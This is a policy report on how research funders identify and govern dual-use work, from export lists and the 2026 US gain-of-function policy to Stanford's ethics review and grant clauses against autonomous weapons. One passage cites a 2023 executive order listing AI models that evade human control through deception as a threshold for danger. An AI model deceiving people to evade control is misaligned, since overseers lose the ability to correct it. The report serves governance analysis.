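| Other funders' interest when the award is made | Others would have paid for the original idea | Few others would have |
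| Winners' topics a few years later | Closer to the uses named in the call | Still on the question they proposed |
| Topics of applicants who narrowly lost | They continue with the original question elsewhere | They drop the question |
| After the military programme ends | Researchers return to their earlier interests | Work on the question shrinks |

A defence agency might rescue a neglected line of research but also steer it towards military use. A civilian agency could then do some good by funding the next stage. A study of these effects would have to follow the whole field, because comparing applicants who won funding with those who didn't would miss how funders shape the field by choosing whom to support.

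Most importantly, the comparison must also include applicants to civilian programmes. Any grant, including one from NSF or a safety foundation, gives researchers some reason to do what the funder wants. If winners of defence awards changed their topics no more than winners of civilian awards on similar subjects, the change would be an effect of competing for grants in general. The Air Force gave Howell and colleagues the identities and scores of rejected companies, which it never publishes. A study of university AI research would need the same kind of data on rejected applicants from at least one defence agency and one civilian agency.

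## Deciding whether a project is dual-use

A funder has to judge whether a proposed project is dual-use before any results exist. There are four common ways to do this. The funder can check a list of controlled items, check a list of worrying experiments, measure what an AI model can do, or judge how someone might foreseeably misuse the work. These methods often lead to different conclusions about the same project.

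In a hypothetical case, a university team seeks funding for software that finds antelope in drone video, follows each animal as it passes behind trees, and records its position on a map. A thermal camera lets the drone work at night. Rangers would use the system to count herds, and the team plans to publish the code, the trained model and the labelled images. Someone else could retrain the software to follow people or vehicles.

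### Lists of controlled items

Governments keep lists of goods, software and technical knowledge that may need a licence before anyone sends them abroad. The main US list of items with both civil and military uses is the Commerce Control List. Applying it takes three steps:

1. Decide whether export law covers the item at all.
2. Find the entry that describes the item and compare its measurable properties with the limits.
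3. Check the destination, the recipient and the intended use, since an item may need a licence for one country and not for another.

Many entries are precise. For example, a civil drone that can fly beyond its operator's sight is on the list if it can stay in the air for an hour or more. The strength of this kind of test is that two engineers with the drone's specifications should reach the same answer within minutes.

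Software is harder to describe. In January 2020 the Commerce Department temporarily added software for training neural networks to recognise objects in geospatial imagery to its export control list. The entry applied only to programs with a particular set of features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of the object. An antelope tracker with all those features might have matched the entry, but without the interface it could have done the same job unlisted. Temporary entries lapse unless the department renews them, so the team would have to check the current list.

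For universities, the first step usually decides the question. US export rules don't cover software or technical information from fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish it and have accepted no restrictions on publication. The rules also exclude most software that is already public. The antelope code is outside export law as long as the team is free to publish it. If a company insisted on secrecy, or a defence agency could block publication, the team would lose the exemption and have to go through the list. The drone and camera are subject to export law either way, because the exemption doesn't cover equipment.

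Export rules don't cover code that has been posted online. This exemption protects open science, but it makes export law a poor test of danger, because posting code is also the easiest way to let an army repurpose it.

### Lists of worrying experiments

Biologists use a different kind of list, based on what an experiment might produce. The 2004 Fink report proposed reviewing seven kinds of experiment, and a US biosecurity advisory board turned them into seven categories in 2007. They include making a biological agent spread more easily and making it resist treatment.

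US policy later combined these categories with a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. According to Medical Xpress (2014), the government checked a few hundred projects involving the listed agents and found that only a handful met the criteria for special attention. The list made screening quick because most biologists could stop once they saw that their agent wasn't on it, but alarming work on an unlisted agent could also go without further screening.

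The rules have changed twice since 2023. A 2024 policy brought dual use research of concern and work on potential pandemic pathogens under one system, which was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month President Trump ordered agencies to write new rules and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes biological agents more dangerous. The United States Government (2026) issued the new rules on 20 July 2026, replacing the 2024 policy and its predecessors.

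The new policy keeps the seven outcomes almost unchanged but drops the list of agents. It applies to any biological agent if the research could have "significant negative societal consequences", and it treats projects as follows:

- Research that seeks one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it gets no federal money.
- Research that could potentially produce one of them can get federal money only after an independent body has reviewed it.
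- Research in a country of concern, or abroad by an institution or person of concern, gets no federal money, even if it is harmless.

A project counts as having "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The policy gives no number for "substantial" or "non-trivial", so two biologists who agree that an experiment has a 5 percent chance of producing a more transmissible virus could still disagree about whether the government may fund it.

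*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, presents the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, disagrees. In a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, he said that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". His view fits the text better, because the government describes the change as a move from using lists to assessing risk, which requires more judgement from reviewers.

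The policy isn't fully in force. Agencies had until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage gives them 180 days, or until mid-January 2027. The National Institutes of Health's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects flagged under the 2025 order would stay paused until the agency set its own requirements. There was no sign of those requirements by early December.

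Federal policy generally doesn't apply to private research, apart from controls on certain dangerous agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). But under the 2026 policy, a university that takes federal life-science money must also look for risky work that other funders pay for, and report it every year.

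The antelope project doesn't involve altering a biological agent, so it can't produce any of the seven outcomes. It is still "life sciences research", which the government defines as any study of living organisms, so an American team applying for federal money would have to attest in writing that tracking antelope is not dangerous gain-of-function research. Where the team flies the drone matters more. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says the funding ban covers researchers in China. Read literally, the ban would stop a federally funded count of Tibetan antelope there but allow the same team to use the same software in Kenya.

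### Extending the list to language models

The 2026 policy largely leaves out AI. The US government does not ban purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless an entity of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House will convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology.

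Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider research on powerful generative AI to be dual use research of concern, and they reword the seven biological categories to fit language models.

| In biology | For language models |
| --- | --- |
| Making an agent more harmful | Producing persuasive disinformation, deepfakes or stronger cyberattacks |
| Weakening immunity or vaccines | Outpacing watermarks, fact-checking and other countermeasures |
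| Resisting treatment or escaping detection | Behaving in ways that people can't predict or detect |
| Spreading more easily | Disguising malicious code, and producing harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Infecting new hosts | Becoming cheap enough for many more people to misuse |
| Making hosts more vulnerable | Making people and professions depend on AI-generated content |
| Creating a new agent or reviving an extinct one | Creating new kinds of harm or automating known attacks |

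Some of the reworded categories describe the whole field better than they describe a single project. Any research that makes language models cheaper fits the fifth category, and any that makes them more useful probably fits the sixth. Grinbaum and Adomaitis accept this because they want to classify the whole field. They don't want to prohibit the research, and they see much of the benefit as political, since the label would make society take the technology's influence seriously. But a funder with 500 proposals on language models can't use categories that fit all of them to decide which 20 to examine closely.

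The underlying objection is that general-purpose models don't fit any list. A virologist can usually state which property of a virus an experiment is meant to change, but a developer who trains a larger language model improves it at thousands of tasks at once, including some that nobody had in mind. A list of harmful purposes would exclude such a model because it has no particular purpose, while a list of possible harmful uses would include every capable model.

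Grinbaum and Adomaitis recognise much of this problem. They write that the lack of a specific purpose makes a model's benefits hard to assess, and that the biological framework made little lasting difference to science. One reason was its language, which required scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible" across fourteen kinds of damage. Their first recommendations for AI are standard tests for intentional abuse and independent red-teaming, with the results published alongside the model. Their proposal therefore depends in practice on measuring what each model can do.

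### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability above which a model gets special treatment. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used one to define a "dual-use foundation model" as a model that performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

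To apply a threshold, evaluators choose a harmful task, build a safe stand-in for it, decide how much help from a model is too much, and compare people who have the model with people who don't. Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is a 20-point rise in the success rate of novices. With ordinary web search, 12 of 40 novices succeed (30 percent). With the model, 22 of another 40 succeed (55 percent). The rise of 25 points is above the threshold, but with groups this small the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 46 points. The model probably helps, but the true rise could be on either side of the threshold.

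Capability thresholds work for general-purpose models because evaluators can test for a dangerous ability whatever the developers intended, but they work badly for research funding because there is no model to test at the proposal stage. The 2023 US executive order on AI partly avoided this problem by requiring companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a number they can estimate in advance. But the amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, and the order itself set the limit a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

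The antelope software is far below any of these thresholds because it can't deceive its operators or help anyone build a weapon of mass destruction. A funder could set a more relevant threshold, such as the ability to follow one person through a crowd for ten minutes after retraining on a few hundred images. The software might well exceed that threshold, but funders can only detect abilities this way if someone has thought to measure them.

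### Judging foreseeable misuse

Without a suitable list or threshold, a reviewer has to think through the particular project. For the antelope software, this could go as follows:

1. **Outputs.** The team will produce code, a trained model, labelled images and records of where the animals are.
2. **Possible misusers.** An army might want to track targets, a border force might want to follow migrants, and poachers might want to find the antelope.
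3. **Extra work needed.** An army or border force would have to retrain the model on videos of people, which are easy to get. Poachers would need only the location records.
4. **What the project adds.** Software for following people already exists, so the code may add little. Nobody else may have the animals' locations.
5. **Severity.** Poaching could wipe out a small herd. Better tracking of people could do far more harm, but only if the team's method improves on what is available.

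The data poses the most immediate danger, which the other tests would miss. It's also the easiest danger to deal with, because the team could publish the code and keep recent locations private.

Researchers don't usually go through such steps. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports on a survey, conducted between April and June 2022, of people who work on language technology. Of the 48 who completed it, 77 percent considered dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Almost a third took no steps to prevent misuse of their work. Another 23 percent mainly tried to choose tasks they believed were hard to misuse, without explaining how they could tell.

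The true level of attention may be even lower, because people who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey. There were 256 participants, nearly all of whom worked in Europe or North America.

Kaffee and colleagues also asked respondents to rate, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse. Practical applications of language technology averaged 4.3, research on ethics 4.1 and interpretability 3.0. Some of these averages may rest on only three answers, so the order means little. Still, researchers seem to see possible misuse even in subjects that a funder might approve automatically as safety research.

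Kaffee and colleagues made an eight-question checklist from the responses. The first question is whether the researchers have stated the intended use. The next four are whether anyone could use the results for surveillance, for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. The last three cover resources for limiting misuse, ethics training and approval by an ethics board.

For the antelope project, the answers on surveillance, military use and oppression are all yes. They would be yes for most software that recognises moving objects, because the questions cover only whether such uses are possible, not how likely or serious they are or how much the project adds. Kaffee and colleagues fairly describe the checklist as a starting point for discussion. They designed it after the survey, so the survey can't show whether people who use it notice more.

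The respondents mostly thought about misuse while choosing an idea or writing up the results, and less after submitting a paper. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once the code or model exists. Funders therefore have a reason to repeat the screening during a project, as the US life-science policy now requires.

### Where the verdicts differ

| Test | Verdict on the antelope software | What could change the verdict |
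| --- | --- | --- |
| Export list | Outside the rules | A sponsor who can block publication |
| US life-science policy | Not dangerous gain-of-function research | Fieldwork in a country of concern, which would rule out federal money |
| Capability threshold | Far below it | A threshold for following people |
| Foreseeable misuse | Has civil and military uses, but probably isn't dual use of concern | A large improvement on existing tracking software |

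Three tests clear the software mainly because governments wrote them for other dangers, so it would be a mistake to judge whether it is dual-use by counting how many tests clear it. Export officials check whether the team needs a licence, and biosecurity officials check whether its work might create a more dangerous pathogen. A funder needs both answers to stay within the law, but neither shows whether the software could help a border force track migrants.

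Case-by-case judgement is the only one of the four approaches that fits the project, but it is also the one most likely to make reviewers disagree. If the funder cares only about civil-military dual use, the project clearly qualifies. Whether the work is of concern depends on how much better the team's method is than existing ones, which nobody will know until the team has built it.

### From computer-vision papers to surveillance patents

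One way to check such judgements is to see where earlier research ended up. In a 2025 *Nature* study, *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues did this for computer vision, the field that includes the antelope software. They examined about 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents that drew on them. Nature Asia reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The researchers also closely read a random sample of 100 papers and patents, and found that 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people.

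This is good evidence that surveillance is a foreseeable use of computer vision in general. It is weaker evidence of harm, because a patent shows that someone claimed an invention, not that anyone built it or used it to oppress people. Data about people can also serve harmless purposes. In a narrower study of algorithms that could surveil individuals or groups, CSET notes that these often have benign commercial uses, such as tagging friends in photographs.

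The findings are also hard to turn into a test for single projects. A funder who flagged every paper that extracts data about people would flag nine-tenths of the field, but would not flag the antelope software, which extracts data only about animals, though it is easy to retrain for people. Such work is rare, as only 1 percent of the sampled documents were aimed solely at things other than humans, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covers a 2023 version of the study.

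The wording of papers can also hide a project's possible uses, because researchers in this field often call anything a program can recognise an "object", including a person. A funder who searched proposals for words such as "surveillance" would therefore miss many relevant projects, and a proposal on "multi-object tracking from aerial video" could be about antelope or pedestrians. Asking applicants what the objects are would help more than adding search terms.

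### Whether reviewers agree

Reviewers may often disagree about the same proposal, in which case the verdict depends on who reads it. Lipsitch and the health department disagree about whether the new US policy is clear. Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that experts never reached a consensus on the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research. When Kaffee and colleagues offered a one-sentence definition of dual use, 56 percent of respondents agreed with it, but most also found it too vague. These disagreements are about rules and definitions, so having several reviewers judge the same proposals independently would be a more direct test.

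The results of such a test need care, because most projects are harmless and reviewers will agree about those. Suppose two reviewers read 100 proposals and each flags ten, but they have only four of those in common. They agree on 88 of the 100, since both flag four and both clear 84. That sounds high. But if each had picked ten proposals at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

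kappa = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The reviewers in this example disagree about most of the projects that either of them finds worrying, even though 88 percent of their verdicts match. A funder who reports only the percentage of matching verdicts therefore gives little evidence that its reviewers agree on which projects are worrying.

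### What mistakes cost

False alarms will usually outnumber real cases, even with good reviewers. Suppose that five of 305 projects are of concern, roughly the proportion in the government's 2014 check, and that a screen catches four of them but wrongly flags 30 of the other 300. The error rate is low, yet only four of the 34 flagged projects, or 12 percent, are of concern. The screen is worth having if the benefit of catching one real case outweighs the harm of 7.5 false alarms.

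For dangerous pathogens, accepting false alarms could easily be justified, since one missed case might start an epidemic, but false alarms still do harm. According to Huxiu, agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the paused work was on antibodies. The reviews are unfinished, so these may not all be false alarms, but the pause itself delays research on treatments. The American Society for Microbiology made a broader complaint in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, warning that the policy's wide categories would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

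The balance is different for the antelope software. A false alarm might make the team miss a migration season and lose a year of data. A missed case couldn't be undone, because nobody can recall published code, but it would do little extra harm if armies already have better trackers. A short review by someone who knows the existing software is probably worthwhile, but a year-long pause isn't.

Penalties also affect which mistakes people make. Under the 2026 policy, researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous gain-of-function work can lose their funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy sets no penalty for flagging too much, so cautious universities will probably send harmless projects for review. Others may avoid the subject altogether, as Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects. She told a reporter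 that she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research.

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because nobody looks at them again. The US policy partly addresses this by allowing the independent review body to randomly audit, each year, up to a quarter of the projects whose researchers declared them not of concern. If it audited 250 of 1,000 such projects and found one mistake, a rough estimate would be four mistakes in total. Funders of AI research could do the same with the proposals they clear, which would take far less work than reviewing everything.

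## Reviewing projects before money is released

University ethics boards in the United States, called institutional review boards (IRBs), protect the people whom researchers study. Because the antelope project studies animals, most IRBs would have no reason to discuss whether a border force might use its software. A funder who wants someone to consider wider harm has to arrange a separate review, ideally before paying.

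### What ethics boards leave out

The principles behind IRBs come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a reaction to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Under the US regulations known as the Common Rule, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* quotes this passage to explain why the university created a separate review process. The limit exists because almost any research could eventually harm someone, so a board that considered every distant effect could block anything.

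Much AI research falls outside even the narrow remit of institutional review boards (IRBs). Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that IRBs usually treat a study of an algorithm as having no human subjects. Many ethics guidelines also exempt some of the datasets that AI researchers use, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). A team could therefore train a facial recognition system on existing photographs without any board asking who might use it. Microsoft Research has run a broader review since 2013 that covers harm to communities and societies, but such reviews are rare.

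### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020 a group at Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to cover the risks that IRBs leave out. Researchers who win a grant from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) can't receive the money until they complete it:

1. Applicants add a statement of about one page to their proposal. For each risk, they describe the possible harm, name a principle that researchers in their field should follow, and commit to applying it in the project.
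2. HAI judges scientific merit as usual and passes on only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two academics read each proposal, one who knows the field and one from a contrasting discipline. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores, then decides which can go ahead and which need a reply.
5. The researchers answer the comments, in writing or in a meeting, and may commit to changes. The exchange takes one to two weeks.
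6. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which releases the money. If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides, according to Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*.

One team proposed sensors to detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers could use the sensors for surveillance but offered no specific protection, so the panel sent the proposal back. The researchers' reply covered data security during the study, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. They then promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel supported the proposal. This safeguard is modest because an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore the papers.

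Researchers on a project using satellite-style sensing for sustainability argued that it added little risk because authoritarian states already had the data to build such models. The panellists pointed out that this was an assumption and suggested ways to guard against misuse, but let the project go ahead without a reply from the researchers.

### What the evaluation found

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

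Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the seed projects, interviewed some of them, and analysed the panel's comments.

| Finding | Result | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing to go through the review again | 100% | Survey, with replies from 23 of 35 projects |
| Felt that it had influenced the project's design | 58% | The same survey |
| Could name a specific change | 4 of 16 people | Interviews |
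| Panel raised a risk the researchers had missed | 26 of 35 projects | Written comments |

The 58 percent figure has a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent. Among researchers whose proposals were returned, 67 percent felt the review had an influence. The Stanford Daily reported that this second figure covered all 16 returned proposals, but the survey went only to researchers with seed projects, so the figure covers at most ten.

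Some researchers felt that the review had influenced their work but could not point to a specific change. One interviewee made privacy the main research question, and another changed how the team worked with local experts. Six had barely started their projects and expected the review to shape them later. The panel's concerns came too late for one interviewee because they were about data the team had already collected.

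The evaluation had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand. Some applicants chose the grant programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive, and others might have made the same changes anyway. The strongest result is therefore the count of 26 projects with newly identified risks. It doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill, but it doesn't show that the projects became less harmful. A funder could test whether review reduces harm by giving the panel's comments to a random half of its lower-risk projects at the start, then asking outsiders to compare the finished work without knowing which projects received comments.

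Stanford HAI (2024) told the National Science Foundation that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, by November 2024. Bias was a risk in 80 percent of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. In the first year, researchers raised misuse in only 10 of 35 statements, and panellists raised it in 8 sets of comments. Some of the increase may be because the template now lists misuse among the common risks.

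The template can also help researchers notice a danger. One team planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, and realised from the template's examples that someone could use the algorithm to find poisons. The panel wanted stronger safeguards than the team proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. The ESR then began developing its own framework for misuse of AI in biomedicine.

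There is less evidence about adoption elsewhere. Stanford University (2023) reported that other programmes on campus were exploring the review and that several major technology companies were using it as a model. That is the university's own account, and it doesn't show whether any company withholds money until a review is complete.

### The European Union's appraisal

The European Commission runs a much larger review system for Horizon Europe. Applicants complete an ethics self-assessment, and scientific experts rank the proposals. According to the Commission's *Ethics in Horizon Europe* (2022), two ethics experts then screen every shortlisted proposal, unless an earlier check has cleared it or sent it straight to a full assessment.

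Proposals with serious or complex issues go to at least four outside experts. The experts can clear a project, ask for more information, or set conditions such as appointing an independent ethics adviser. The Commission must hold a second assessment before it can declare a proposal unacceptable.

For AI projects, scientific experts also judge whether the proposed system is technically robust, which includes accuracy and resistance to attack, and the ethics experts take that judgement into account (Karatzas, 2022). Robustness counts towards the score for scientific excellence, so safety can affect which projects win funding. NSF's two criteria do not guarantee that safety will be considered.

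Outside experts in Europe also find problems that applicants miss. Under the previous programme, Horizon 2020, they identified twice as many ethics issues as applicants did in a set of basic research and training schemes, and cleared 42 percent of those proposals without conditions. For Horizon Europe, the Austrian funding agency FFG puts the share cleared without conditions at 90 percent of signed projects.

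This doesn't mean projects have become less worrying. Horizon 2020's experts turned ethics issues into contractual requirements, whereas Horizon Europe's experts only flag most of them and save requirements for serious or complex cases. The newer figure also leaves out projects the Commission refused, because they never get a signed agreement.

The University of Leeds tells applicants that some proposals go through a security review separate from the ethics review. The security review covers issues such as classified information and results that criminals or terrorists could misuse, so a project with no ethical problems can still raise security concerns. If the EU opens its next research programme to dual-use projects, more proposals will probably need both reviews.

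### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have influence over researchers regardless of who funds their work. In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society, good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words, and about 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable". The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model, was 4,337 words.

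Researchers who submitted theoretical papers could opt out if they saw no particular application, yet three-quarters of them wrote something. That supports the rule, although a word count doesn't measure how much thought went into what they wrote.

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements closely. Bias came up in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent and effects on jobs in 6 percent. Some authors described only benefits. Others wrote that their work "does not present any foreseeable societal consequence", wording copied from the conference's guidance. In an earlier survey of 50 researchers, cited in the paper, respondents saw the statement as a burden, and most spent less than two hours on it.

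NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021 and replaced it with a checklist that includes a question about negative effects. The checklist is still compulsory, according to the NeurIPS handbook (2026). Reviewers can flag a paper for ethics experts, who can advise but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. The conference also refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. This restriction, like Horizon Europe's civilian-only rule, depends on the purpose of the work rather than on who might use it later.

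### When review comes after the work

Authors have usually collected their data and finished their experiments by the time they submit a paper. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) examines 446 papers submitted to ICLR, another large machine learning conference, that reviewers flagged on ethical grounds and that were not accepted. All 446 later appeared elsewhere in a new version, and the study compares that version with the one submitted to ICLR.

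| Change related to the ethics flag | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. The next conference's reviewers might never learn about the earlier concern. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose past flags when they resubmit, and that conferences review ethics before the experiments are finished. The chairs of NAACL, a language technology conference, had likewise written in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that ethics review should happen before submission as far as possible.

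Some flags were probably mistakes, so the 83 percent of papers with no change to the research overstates how often authors ignored a valid concern. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main track had no apparent ethical problem. The 83 percent figure also leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

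The 17 percent comes from reading papers and Stanford's 58 percent from asking researchers how they felt, so the gap between them doesn't show that early review works more than three times as well. The four of 16 interviewees who could name a change are a closer match, but 25 percent of such a small group is not reliably different from 17 percent. The case for early review is mainly that changing a plan costs less than repeating an experiment.

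Reviewing a project before releasing money isn't enough on its own, but a funder can review it again afterwards. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue for this second review in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, partly because some researchers treat advance approval as a formality.

### A sequence for funders

The sequence below combines parts of the Stanford and EU procedures and adds an independent appeal.

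| When | Who | Possible outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the application | The applicants | A one-page statement of risks and planned safeguards |
| After the merit ranking, before any offer | Trained staff | Clear the project with comments, or send it to the panel |
| Within the next two weeks | One reader from the field and one who studies the likely harm | Approve, approve with commitments, ask for a reply, or recommend refusal |
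| Once the panel has reported | The head of the funding programme | Release or withhold the money, with written reasons for overruling the panel |
| If anyone involved objects | People who neither chose the project nor reviewed it | Confirm the decision, or order a new review |
| Every year, and when plans change | The original readers | Continue, revise or pause |

For the antelope project, the reviewers could be a computer-vision researcher and someone who studies poaching or border surveillance. They would apply the dual-use tests the funder has chosen. A promise to keep recent animal locations private might be enough for approval in one round.

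Someone outside the funding programme should hear appeals, because the programme's head has already decided that the project is worth funding. At Stanford, HAI's leaders settle disputes about projects that HAI selected. Researchers can expect a sympathetic hearing, but a panellist who thinks a project is dangerous has nobody neutral to appeal to.

### How reviews fail

Applicants learn what reviewers want to read. Many of Stanford's first statements named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the ESR began requiring a specific safeguard. Researchers asked for more examples and prompts, though one warned that statements could become "template-y". Open questions, however, may fail to draw out the larger risks. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes a funder that asked applicants about risks. Most named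 minor ones, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society. Asking what the project adds to existing technology should make a stock answer harder to write.

Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a problem. In 2021 NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Cohen's kappa was 0.11, not much better than chance. The ethics experts who reviewed flagged papers did better by this measure. They split on whether there was any problem in about a quarter of cases, for a kappa of roughly 0.5. The two figures come from different mixes of papers, so the gap may not be entirely due to expertise, but it supports using trained people for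 the first screening.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid inside one university. Stanford's panellists judge their own colleagues, so they write their first comments anonymously and the chairs handle later contact. This protects them from resentment, but everyone involved still benefits when the university's projects go ahead. One of the ESR's founders was also a dean who supervised some of the researchers and panellists. That founder took no part in analysing the evaluation data. The European Commission uses readers from other institutions, and doing the same at Stanford would reduce the problem.

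Outside readers cost more. If two readers each spend three hours on a proposal, 400 proposals take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Bernstein and colleagues think a first check by staff could halve the number of proposals academics need to read. Stanford HAI suggested that NSF add one or two reviewers to its existing merit panels, which may take less time than creating a separate board. A delay of one or two weeks is short compared with the months some American biology projects have spent on hold.

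A board that rarely or never refuses anything is harder to judge. Stanford's panel supported all of its first 41 proposals, and NeurIPS rejected one of the 265 main-track papers that reviewers flagged in 2021. So few refusals could mean that reviewers fix problems or that they give in. Chance matters too, since a panel that refuses 7 percent of proposals in the long run would still have a 5 percent chance of refusing none of its first 41.

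At least one Stanford panellist wanted to veto several projects. Most of the researchers interviewed accepted that the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal, though many wanted it to try discussion first. Some engineers objected that fear of harm could stop people from studying important questions. Bernstein and colleagues reply that researchers can still seek money elsewhere, but researchers have fewer alternatives as more funders adopt similar reviews.

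A funder could test whether a panel is willing to refuse projects by occasionally submitting an invented proposal that is scientifically strong but has no workable safeguard. If the panel approves it in return for a promise to mention the risk in future papers, the panel's other approvals deserve less trust.

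## Writing terms that limit later use

Once the money arrives, researchers can easily forget safeguards they promised to a review panel, unless the grant agreement includes them. The agreement also has to give the funder a way to detect a breach and a remedy for it.

### What a funder can require

| Term | What the recipient accepts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on a named application | No work on, for example, autonomous weapons | People disagree about what the name covers |
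| Civilian-only clause | The work aims only at civil uses | It doesn't bind whoever uses the results later |
| Limit on transfer or sale | Notice or consent before results change hands | Open publication avoids it |
| Use-restricted licence | Anyone who uses the code or model must accept limits | The owner can't see most users |
| Staged payment | Each instalment depends on keeping the terms | The funder has nothing to withhold after the last one |
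| Audit right | The funder can inspect records | Inspections cost money and stop at the recipient's door |
| Repayment | The recipient returns the money after a breach | A breach may earn more than it costs |

Staged payment, audits and repayment help enforce a grant's other terms but set no limits by themselves. They have little force when the grant is small.

Suppose a foundation gives a university team $400,000 to build software that makes image recognition harder to fool, the problem GARD addressed, and forbids its use in autonomous weapons. If the foundation pays in four equal installments, it can withhold $300,000 after the first payment but nothing after the last, when the software is most useful to a weapons maker.

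A repayment clause lasts longer but may not deter anyone. If the foundation has a 25 percent chance of discovering a breach and can reclaim the whole $400,000 grant, the expected cost of a breach is $100,000. If a weapons contract would earn the team's start-up $1 million, the foundation would have to claim $4 million to deter the breach through money alone. American and English courts can refuse to enforce an agreed sum that they consider a penalty.

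Concern for its reputation may limit a university's military work even when no contract term does. In February 2018 KAIST, a South Korean university, announced that it was developing military AI with the arms producer Hanwha Systems. *Conflicted intelligence* (Beck, Beenes and Kayser, 2020) recounts that scientists called for a boycott, and KAIST publicly promised not to develop autonomous weapons. The scientists could object because KAIST had announced the project, and they would probably not have noticed a quiet licensing deal.

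### The European Defence Fund's exclusion

The European Defence Fund pays for military technology, but the European Union law that governs it, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), bars it from supporting the development of "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over choosing and attacking human targets. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, calls the regulation the first binding act at the international level to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

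The restriction is loosely worded. A weapon seems to be eligible if a person could control it, even if an army would normally operate it without human control. The restriction applies only to use "against humans", so it doesn't cover a drone that attacks radar stations, and it exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The regulation defines 24 terms, but not "meaningful human control".

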